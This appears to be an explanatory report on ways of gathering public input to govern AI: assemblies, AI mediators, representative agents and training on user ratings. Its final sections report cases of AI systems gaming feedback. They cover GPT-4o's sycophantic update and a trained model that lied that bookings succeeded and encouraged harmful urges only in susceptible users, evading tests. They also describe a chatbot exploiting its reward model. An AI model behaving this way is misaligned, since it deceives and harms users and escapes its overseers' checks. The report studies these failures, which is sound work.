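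The argument depends on how each country values the outcomes. If a country preferred racing against a rival that had slowed down to a shared slowdown, it would race whatever the rival did, and no witness could change its mind. Landemore and Tang reply that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. This is plausible to someone who thinks the danger is large, but some officials in Washington and Beijing evidently don't think it is.

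A global assembly may also not be credible to everyone. Members from a country that punishes dissent might not feel free to disagree with their government, and other governments would take that into account. The assembly would probably be more useful for deciding how much risk is acceptable than for confirming that a rival has kept its word. It could set risk thresholds in place of the companies, and technical teams could check whether anyone has crossed them.

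### Who writes the questions

Whoever organises a panel can influence its answers by choosing the topics. Meta's participants in 2023 discussed how human a chatbot should seem, but none of the proposals was about whether Meta should use people's conversations to sell advertising. Meta also chose the four countries.

Wording also matters, even after a weekend of discussion. In Brazil, 64% of participants agreed that people should be able to interact with chatbots in any way they desire within the law, but 78% agreed that developers should train chatbots to offer friendly companionship only, not romance. At least 42% must have agreed with both statements. A company could therefore cite these results to support either permitting or banning chatbot romances.

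The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose in every country after the forum, including from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 50% to 54% in the United States. Participants may simply have learned about benefits they hadn't known of, but an AI company that pays for a forum with this effect should expect some suspicion.

Organisers reply that outsiders vet the briefing papers and that participants write their own questions for the experts. These safeguards make one-sided information less likely, but they don't let anyone add a proposal to the final questionnaire. A citizens' assembly can do better by leaving time for members to raise subjects the organisers left out.

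Letting members set the whole agenda also has a drawback. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on an effective altruism forum, raises the concern that a global assembly might overlook the dangers of advanced AI because few people outside a handful of countries would think to bring them up. It gives the hypothetical example of a world assembly on the environment in the early 1970s, which might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait. Governments might then have cited that conclusion for decades as an excuse not to act on climate change.

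An organization with no product to defend should therefore commission the panel, and groups that disagree with each other should each be able to add subjects to its agenda. The panel should also meet again so that an early mistake isn't treated as the public's final view.

### Whether panels can keep up

Stanford published its main report on the October 2023 forum in April 2024. AI companies can release several new models in six months. The 2023 participants discussed chatbots, and within two years Stanford was asking people about AI agents that can spend users' money.

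*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of choosing decision-makers by lottery, argues that panels can reconvene quickly and that several can work in parallel on subjects such as safety and the economy. It cites ten European Citizens' Panels, which brought together about 2,000 randomly selected citizens from across the EU. These panels are good evidence that people can deliberate across borders and languages, but not that they can do so at short notice.

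Landemore proposes starting with the fastest method, in which AI companies question their own users. ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, so companies could reach a large part of humanity within a week, and slower assemblies could improve on the result later. She accepts that the first draft would come from an unrepresentative group, but points out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. The comparison is less reassuring than she intends, because women waited a very long time for that correction. If AI moves as fast as she fears, people without internet access may not get a chance to amend the rules.

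Some answers also stay useful for longer than others. People who don't want a chatbot to secretly use their past conversations will probably feel the same about the next model. An opinion about whether agents are reliable enough to book a flight could be out of date before it is published. A standing panel would help with questions whose answers date quickly, because its members would already know the basics. Members would need limited terms, though, since someone who has spent three years reading about AI no longer thinks like a typical member of the public.

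### Which questions suit a panel

The 2023 forum also tested how much participants learned. After the weekend, half of the Americans knew that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it makes something up and presents it as fact, up from 34% before. In Brazil the figure rose from 25% to 33%. Only 24% of Americans and 21% of Spaniards knew what kind of data developers use to train language models. The briefing papers contained the answers to both questions.

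People who can't answer them after a weekend of study shouldn't have to work out why a model has malfunctioned. But they don't need to know about training data to decide whether a company should tell them that it is using their old conversations. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, replies to the technical objection by separating four jobs that people might give to an assembly:

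| Job | Does it suit an assembly? | In the case of a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what society values and how much risk it will accept | Yes | Should a career break count against an applicant? |
| Diagnosing a technical failure | No | Why did the software start ranking carers lower? |
| Responding to an emergency | Only by setting limits in advance | When must the employer switch the software off? |
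| Reviewing whether an institution acted legitimately | Yes | Did the employer switch it off when it should have? |

Diagnosis needs speed and specialist knowledge, and may involve details that are dangerous to share, such as how to get around a safeguard. Officials also have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly can decide beforehand what they are allowed to do. This partly answers the objection that assemblies are too slow, because the discussion takes place before anything has gone wrong.

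The division is sensible, but values and technical facts can be hard to separate. Suppose an assembly says that the employer must switch off the software if it treats carers "much worse" than other applicants. Someone has to turn this into a number, and that person could make the rule strict or meaningless. The assembly could choose the number itself, for instance by requiring that carers with equal qualifications reach the shortlist at least 90% as often as other applicants. To choose sensibly, its members would need to know how many wrong rankings each limit would allow and how many good candidates the employer might lose by enforcing it.

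They would have to get those estimates from experts, and later rely on experts to tell them whether the employer had kept to the limit. An assembly can insist on hearing from specialists who disagree, so its members are more likely than survey respondents to notice a weak claim. It also needs the right to demand the employer's records, because a review that uses only what the employer chooses to share will usually find that the employer behaved well.

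## Using AI to combine or represent people's views

A citizens' assembly can spend days on one question partly because it is small. If 100,000 people wrote down their views on hiring software, no team of facilitators could read them all in time to be useful. Language models can do some of this work. In mediation, people write and revise their own opinions, and a model drafts a statement they might agree on. A model can also write a short list of statements that covers the range of views in a group. The most ambitious systems use models to stand in for people who aren't there.

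### The Habermas Machine

The best-tested mediator comes from a team based mainly at Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works like a mediator who meets each side privately. About five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spend roughly 15 minutes on it:

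1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank every draft.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the drafts that the group will see.
5. The members rank those drafts themselves, and the same rule selects a winner.
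6. Each member writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the members vote again.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs. Suppose five people are discussing hiring software, and the second model predicts these rankings:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Allow it | Allow it if a person reviews rejections | Ban it |
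| 2 | Ban it | Allow it if a person reviews rejections | Allow it |
| 1 | Allow it if a person reviews rejections | Allow it | Ban it |

The compromise wins because it beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, even though only one person ranks it first. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote under this rule, which is useful because language models often write the same thing in several ways. The researchers tested the system with different parts removed and found that this simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements.

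### How well it mediates

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. Most came from a crowdsourcing website, and only 200 belonged to a representative sample.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus if the group preferred their statement. The groups chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. The machine wrote longer statements (126 words on average, against 105), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

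The AI did modestly better than amateur human mediators. These mediators also had no critique round, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done after hearing the group's objections.

The critiques helped. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people liked it more only because they had put work into it, the researchers ran another experiment in which a machine wrote some of the revised statements without being given the critiques. People ranked those lower.

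Groups also became less divided. The larger side's lead on an issue grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not move closer together. But an exploratory analysis found a similar movement when a human mediator's statement won, so mediation in general may explain the change. If so, the machine's main advantage is that it takes seconds rather than several minutes.

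The representative sample discussed nine questions in a virtual assembly of three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The sessions had no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts. A group that wrongly believes a hiring tool is accurate could therefore agree on a well-written statement that repeats the mistake.

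*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) returns to these experiments to discuss how such a system might serve very large groups. As of early December 2026, no independent team seems to have published a repeat of the comparison with humans. The machine has also worked only with groups of about five. Newer models can read a thousand opinions at once, but a statement that satisfies a thousand people is probably harder to write, and more likely to be vague, than one that satisfies five.

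*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as a form of autonomy, because Habermas did not think discussion should be steered towards agreement. Tessler and his team reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. That is a good reply for a group that wants to understand its own views, but a developer deciding how a chatbot should handle abortion needs to know how many people hold each view, which a single statement may not reveal.

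### Five statements for a hundred people

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for producing a short list of statements that can contradict each other. A language model writes new statements and predicts how highly each person would rate them, whereas Polis, the voting website that Anthropic used, can only pick from statements that participants have typed.

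Suppose 100 people write about hiring software, and a program must choose five statements to represent their views, one for every 20 people. The program looks for a statement that any 20 of them would all rate highly, scoring each candidate by the lowest rating among its 20 strongest supporters. It adds the best candidate to the list, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the search among the remaining 80, then 60, and so on.

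Now suppose that people like only statements that express their own view:

| View | People | Places if the five most popular statements win | Places in blocks of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must review every rejection | 60 | 5 | 3 |
| Employers should not use the software | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| The software is welcome because replies come faster | 20 | 0 | 1 |

If statements were chosen by popularity, the largest group could fill the whole list with versions of its view. Giving one place to each block of 20 people limits that group to three, perhaps for statements about who should do the review, how quickly it should happen, and whether the applicant should get reasons.

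Fish and her co-authors prove a guarantee about such lists. The process matches each of n people to one of the k statements on the list. If a group of at least n/k people would all rate some statement θ or higher, at least one of them must be matched to a statement that he or she also rates θ or higher. The statement the group would rate highly can be any that someone could write, including one the software never produced.

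Guaranteeing that "at least one member" of a group gets a statement she rates highly can leave the rest of the group without one. Suppose 20 people would give a ban the top rating, but one of them likes a statement about human review just as much. If the software puts her in an earlier block, only 19 supporters of a ban remain, which is too few to earn a place. The guarantee still holds because she has a statement she rates highly, even if the other 19 get one they like less.

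The proof also assumes that the language model writes the best possible statements and predicts ratings perfectly, which no model does. In the researchers' tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. It put 87% of pairs of ratings in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the theory to imperfect models and shows that the guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow.

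They also let the list vary in length and number of statements within a word limit. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a list that gives both views equal space would badly mislead a reader. Their version gives the majority view nine-tenths of the words.

### Testing the list

The original team tried its method on abortion policy. The software wrote five statements based on opinions from a survey of 100 US residents. Three were pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

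A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When the researchers just asked GPT-4o to write five statements from the same survey answers, the figure was 78. So the high ratings came mostly from having five statements and a capable model, and the more elaborate procedure added a little.

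The procedure did better on proportionality. Using a common rating threshold, the researchers looked for groups whose members all preferred a statement on the other list to the ones they had been given. The largest such group had five members for the researchers' own list and nine for GPT-4o's. Both are well below the 20 needed to break the guarantee, although the test covered only ten of all possible statements.

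For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a sensible check in which participants vote on each other's statements as well as on the software's list. The organisers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement had enough support to show that the list had ignored a group. People would then make the final decision even if the model was badly wrong.

An earlier pilot used the method to produce five statements summarising US opinion on how far chatbots should adapt to each user. A developer could learn more from such a list than from Anthropic's public constitution, which left out the statements that divided people. The developer would still have to decide what its model should do when the five statements conflict.

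### Whether models flatten minority views

People often worry that AI-written summaries sound balanced but leave out unusual opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models for this problem. In one part of the study, 1,000 Americans wrote about tariffs and another 1,000 wrote about how AI had changed their lives. They also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. A separate model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, then scored how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

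People who thought they were in the minority got lower scores from every model. The gap was about 0.02 on AI and up to 0.08 on tariffs, which is about as large as the difference between the best and worst models in the study. When the researchers picked people at random instead, the gap almost disappeared.

The researchers also used software to find people whose opinions were unusual in content, and most models represented these opinions less well too. Fewer than one in ten of these people considered their own views rare, and fewer than one in ten of those who considered their views rare were in the group the software found. One person linked tariffs to conversations about race but didn't think her view was rare. Organisers who protect only people who say they hold minority views will therefore miss others. The scoring model weakens this evidence because its scores correlated only moderately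 with human judgments (about 0.48, where 1 is perfect).

The Habermas Machine did better on its own test. Minorities made up 29% of its groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after the critiques. The two studies measured different things, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a system that counts each person's predicted vote takes minorities into account by design, unlike a chatbot told to summarise 1,000 comments. The critique round also let people in the minority object, which nobody could do in the summary study.

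### Following one's words to the result

Participants can see what they wrote and what the AI produced, but not how the AI got from one to the other. Tessler and colleagues accept that this opacity can undermine the legitimacy of the result, and recommend building fairness rules into the system and monitoring whether it follows them.

The voting stage is the easiest part to inspect. Anyone can check the Schulze calculation if the organisers publish the predicted rankings, and members can compare their predicted ranking with the one they would have given. The drafting stage is harder to inspect. Suppose an applicant writes that career breaks shouldn't count against carers, and the final statement mentions only "fair treatment". She can't tell whether the model missed her point, left it out as too divisive, or included it in a draft that lost the simulated election. If the organisers published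 the losing drafts, she could rule out at least one of these explanations.

Whoever runs the system also decides what counts as fair. A 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine used several rules for choosing a statement, from one that gave everyone's ratings equal weight to one that counted only the unhappiest person's rating. These rules can select different statements even when people's opinions are the same. An employer that chose the rule after seeing the results could get the statement it wanted without changing anyone's words.

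In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) prefer software that finds agreement among statements people have written, because software that writes the agreement itself may replace their discussion. Limiting software to this role makes the result easier to trace, but it would also give up the new compromises that made the Habermas Machine useful. Letting people critique and reject the model's drafts seems better.

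### Agents that deliberate for absent people

Mediation still requires people to turn up and write. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this for their users. Each agent interviews its user and saves notes on their views. It checks the open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those for which its notes seem sufficient. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The website recalculates the winning statement whenever anything changes. Users may first learn of a discussion from a weekly email asking them to review something their agent did.

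By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The researchers did not directly measure how often an opinion matched what its user would have written.

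Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that when an agent's notes don't cover a subject, its opinions reflect the language model's tendencies instead. A view shared by fifty agents could then appear to have fifty supporters, even if it came mostly from one model.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran a controlled comparison with 746 Americans. Each participant helped to divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. For privacy, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance. Everyone tried three processes in random order:

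| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Spoke for themselves in a group with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an agent, which then spoke for them in the group | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one model, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

The researchers report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a separate satisfaction questionnaire. Using the ratings in the table, the figure is (6.9 − 6.1) / (7.6 − 6.1), or about 53%. None of the three processes included a second person, so the study can't show how agents compare with a real public meeting. When asked to imagine a discussion with other people, participants split evenly on whether they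 would prefer it to sending an agent.

Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. This is the study's only evidence on accuracy with real people, and it depends on participants noticing mistakes. A few noticed that their agent didn't argue forcefully enough, including one who felt that the agent "was steamrolled".

### Who gets more influence

The same team ran 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, to see what gave an agent more influence. They measured how close the group's final budget was to the one each simulated person wanted:

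similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

Agents had more influence when they spoke later or when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less, or state exact numbers. Agents based on Claude also got closer to what their person wanted than agents based on four other models. Two applicants with equally good arguments about a hiring tool could therefore have unequal influence because only one knew to tell her agent to cooperate less. Four-fifths of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

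The researchers chose budgets because their first task, writing a policy, had produced almost no conflict. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. Anyone who used such agents to predict whether the public would accept an AI rule would probably predict acceptance far too often.

Other evidence on simulated people is mixed. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), a game-theoretic study, finds that AI representatives can come close to the decisions a team would make itself, particularly when its members disagree. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared real people's answers with those of "digital twins", models set up to answer as a particular person would. The twins captured how individuals think only slightly better than models that had no information about the person.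 Their answers were also more rational, better informed and more favourable to technology than people's answers, and this last bias is especially unhelpful in a consultation about AI.

### Consent and complaint

An employer could simulate 10,000 job applicants and report that most of them accept its hiring tool, but none of them would have actually agreed to anything. Simulated applicants will also never receive a rejection email, notice that the software misread a degree, and ask someone to fix it. Low and colleagues similarly point out that the real people behind simulations usually cannot see, approve or correct what a model produces for them.

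Their own website does let users edit their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, or withdraw an opinion altogether. But of the 91 users whose agents had run on the site and submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been happy with their agents, but it's at least as likely that they never looked. A correction usually updates the agent's notes but leaves its opinions in earlier discussions unchanged, so a user whose agent has misstated her view in 30 discussions would have to find and fix all 30 herself.

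An organiser could reduce this problem by asking each person to approve what the agent says for them before counting it as their opinion. This would slow the process and exclude people who never reply.

### Gains in scale and cost

Consulting people without AI also has limits. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and others helped redesign the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Both doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years. In-person assemblies can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and usually have no more than 200 members.

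AI makes it much cheaper to include each additional participant. Enríquez and colleagues note that this extra cost is mostly computing, and that the price of output of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year. AI can also bring in people who would struggle with a policy document by translating it or simplifying its wording. The savings are largest when a model replaces the people who read, sort and translate contributions, which doesn't require replacing the contributors.

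Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also discuss subjects that need technical training, or confidential company information. This is the least convincing use, because people who can't see the information can't tell whether their agent used it well, so they would be trusting both the company and the agent.

The savings are also lost if people decline to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation when AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A consultation about AI that put off AI's critics would seriously underrepresent their views.

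### Helping people accept a decision they opposed

Political scientists call losing voters' willingness to accept the result "losers' consent." Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI tools could increase it. They recruited 181 Americans to vote on three proposals about work, including a $30 minimum wage.

About half of the participants gave a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw an interactive chart that placed other participants by their predicted support for each proposal. They could also listen to recordings of those participants describing their experiences. Some people got both tools and some got neither. Everyone then learned that each decision had gone against them.

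Among people who had not given an interview, the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Its effect on willingness to comply was smaller and less certain, at 0.34. The interview mainly made people feel heard. It also seems to have weakened the chart's effect on trust, which was only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed. The researchers suspect that these people had invested more in the process and so took losing harder.

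The chart didn't change people's support for the policies, but it seems to have increased their acceptance. A fair process should do this for people who lose, but this one was unfair because the researchers had fixed every result in advance and chosen which participants to display so that the chart matched the result. One person who saw the chart suspected that the percentages weren't real, then decided that the participants were genuine after hearing her own recording. Another, who had not seen the chart, correctly said the system was "rigged".

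## Ratings and other feedback from everyday use

Companies receive far more feedback from everyday use than from panels, votes or consultations, which someone has to organise. Users press thumbs up or down, choose between two answers shown side by side, or ask for a new answer because the first was no good.

Companies also learn from behavior that users don't think of as feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One signal Meta tried was whether the user replied within ten minutes. A reply complaining that the answer was useless also counts as continuing the conversation.

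Button ratings are also hard to interpret, because the company receives the same signal whatever the user's reason. People may press thumbs down because an answer was wrong, because it was too long, or because it was correct but they didn't want to hear it.

### From a heart to a change in behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a company can use ratings. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do this for about one reply in 1,000. The Meta team collected a million replies, choosing them so that a tenth had hearts. They then trained a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, to predict whether a reply would get a heart.

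Next, the team used the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot wrote four answers to a prompt from a real conversation, the reward model picked the one most likely to get a heart, and training made answers like it more likely. The team used other prompts to train the chatbot to be helpful and safe, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They made three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts and ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to random groups of users and compares the results.

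| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in consecutive replies, including to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

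The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that this gain came while maintaining helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with the 16% fall in the same version's helpfulness score.

A user who adds a heart to say thanks has no reason to suspect that she is training a chatbot to end conversations early. She doesn't know which other signals the company uses or how much weight it gives to hearts. Even the researchers struggled to work out what the model had learned from the hearts, and relied partly on reading its answers.

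### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

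Among other changes, the update altered memory and how recent the training data was, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI already used several signals that scored answers for things like correctness, safety and agreement with the Model Spec. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9.

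| Share of the total score from thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74 |
| 40% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.78 |

Training favours honesty in the first case and flattery in the second, even though the answers and the users' tastes are the same in both. OpenAI hasn't said how much weight the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the episode, blames the ratings specifically, but OpenAI calls its own explanation an early assessment and says that each of the changes may have contributed.

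OpenAI tested the update before release, and most of the results looked good. Its standard tests didn't measure sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update.

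The A/B test was a poor check on this mistake because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to get more thumbs up will probably do well in a test that counts them.

Users soon complained that the model had become fawning. One post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, said the model called people brilliant, visionary and "sometimes even divine". OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI doesn't say how much the complaints influenced its decisions compared with its own monitoring.

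Users helped both cause and expose the problem. Their complaints were more useful than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because they described what the model was doing, and because people could notice a pattern across several conversations, while someone rating a single compliment may just enjoy it.

OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. These changes give testers more power to overrule the ratings. OpenAI did not say it would stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

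### Experiments with simulated users

A few months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how much worse the problem could get. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They retrained the model after each round of conversations.

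In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging the urge. The model was safe at first but learned to encourage such urges within a few rounds. In another setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to lie and say the booking had gone through.

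The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users easy to influence. The other 98% gave good ratings for sensible advice. A model that encourages nobody would please 98 out of 100 users, so to please the other two as well, a model has to identify them and treat them differently. The trained model did this using background information about each user, encouraging the susceptible ones and giving the rest appropriate advice.

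This is hard to detect from average ratings, because a model that harms two users in 100 can still have a slightly higher average. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it either. Adding safety examples did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's test scores. When the researchers had another model filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips, for instance by mentioning bad weather.

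All the users were simulated, and the researchers had decided in advance that some would reward harmful advice. The experiments therefore show how training on such ratings can affect a model, but not how many real people would give them. Williams and colleagues got similar results with larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, though these were far less capable than today's.

### What later studies found in commercial models

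More recent research has used commercial models and real people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every one of these posts. On average, the models said the poster wasn't at fault in 51% of cases.

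The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half used a version that affirmed their actions about as often as commercial models did, and half used one that didn't. On a seven-point scale, people who used the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings would have made it more flattering and its users less likely to apologise.

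Cheng and colleagues published a version in the journal *Science* in March 2026 that adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In this version, they found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ratings that Claude users gave in ordinary use. They searched for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against those values, such as when Claude confirms a conspiracy theory or writes a breakup message for the user to send. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations in a week of December 2025.

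Users gave thumbs up to moderate and severe cases more often than to other conversations. Ratings were below the usual level when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgments or sent the messages it wrote, and some of these users said they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies a reward in training. Although this model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. A developer therefore can't assume that other training signals will correct for what users like in the moment.

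Neither study shows a commercial model singling out susceptible users the way the model in the 2024 experiments did. Flattery may also be decreasing. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models but hasn't disappeared. Some ChatGPT users say its flattery is as bad as ever, but a reporter who tried five ways of provoking it disagreed in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. Five attempts can't settle the question, but the 51% figure from 2025 shouldn't be taken as a measurement of current models.

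### What ratings are good for

Companies usually pay trained annotators to compare a model's answers using written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that this measures what the company thinks users want, and that users often want something else. User ratings come from people with a real problem to solve, in situations the guideline writers may never have imagined.

Ratings also arrive quickly. Stanford took six months to publish its main report on Meta's first public forum, whereas OpenAI withdrew its update within days. They can also help before a release. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts, so Meta could spot an unpopular version before giving it to everyone.

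Conversations can reveal problems even when users don't press a feedback button. Nie and colleagues found that Meta's AI characters often answered in English when people wrote to them in Hindi, which a developer whose testers all wrote in English would have missed. The researchers built training examples from these failures, and the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult set of test prompts.

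Written reactions within a conversation contain more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they're harder to use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative reactions followed an unsatisfying answer and so pointed to real faults. Training on these reactions improved a model's results on an easier benchmark but not on a harder one.

Ratings are most useful for things a user can judge immediately, such as whether an answer is in the right language or refuses a harmless request. They are much less useful for judging accuracy. The reward model that predicted hearts well was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

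### Correcting for momentary approval

The simplest remedy is to give ratings less weight. With the lower weight in Meta's experiment, hearts increased less, helpfulness fell less, and the model didn't repeat goodbyes. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding a predicted heart only when the answer is helpful. This should prevent unnecessary goodbyes, but they haven't tested it.

The team behind Meta's characters was more cautious about user ratings. Users tended not to give a thumbs up to a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer later, so a model trained on these ratings would learn to give a long answer instead of asking. Users also gave many of their thumbs up at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. The team therefore relied mainly on annotators' preferences. It used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation only to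 help choose which answers to train on.

Even then, people who chatted with one version of the chatbot did so 2.9% less, although a reward model built from user conversations preferred that version to its predecessor 70.7% of the time. The team took this as a sign that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and now tries to keep such preference rates below 65%.

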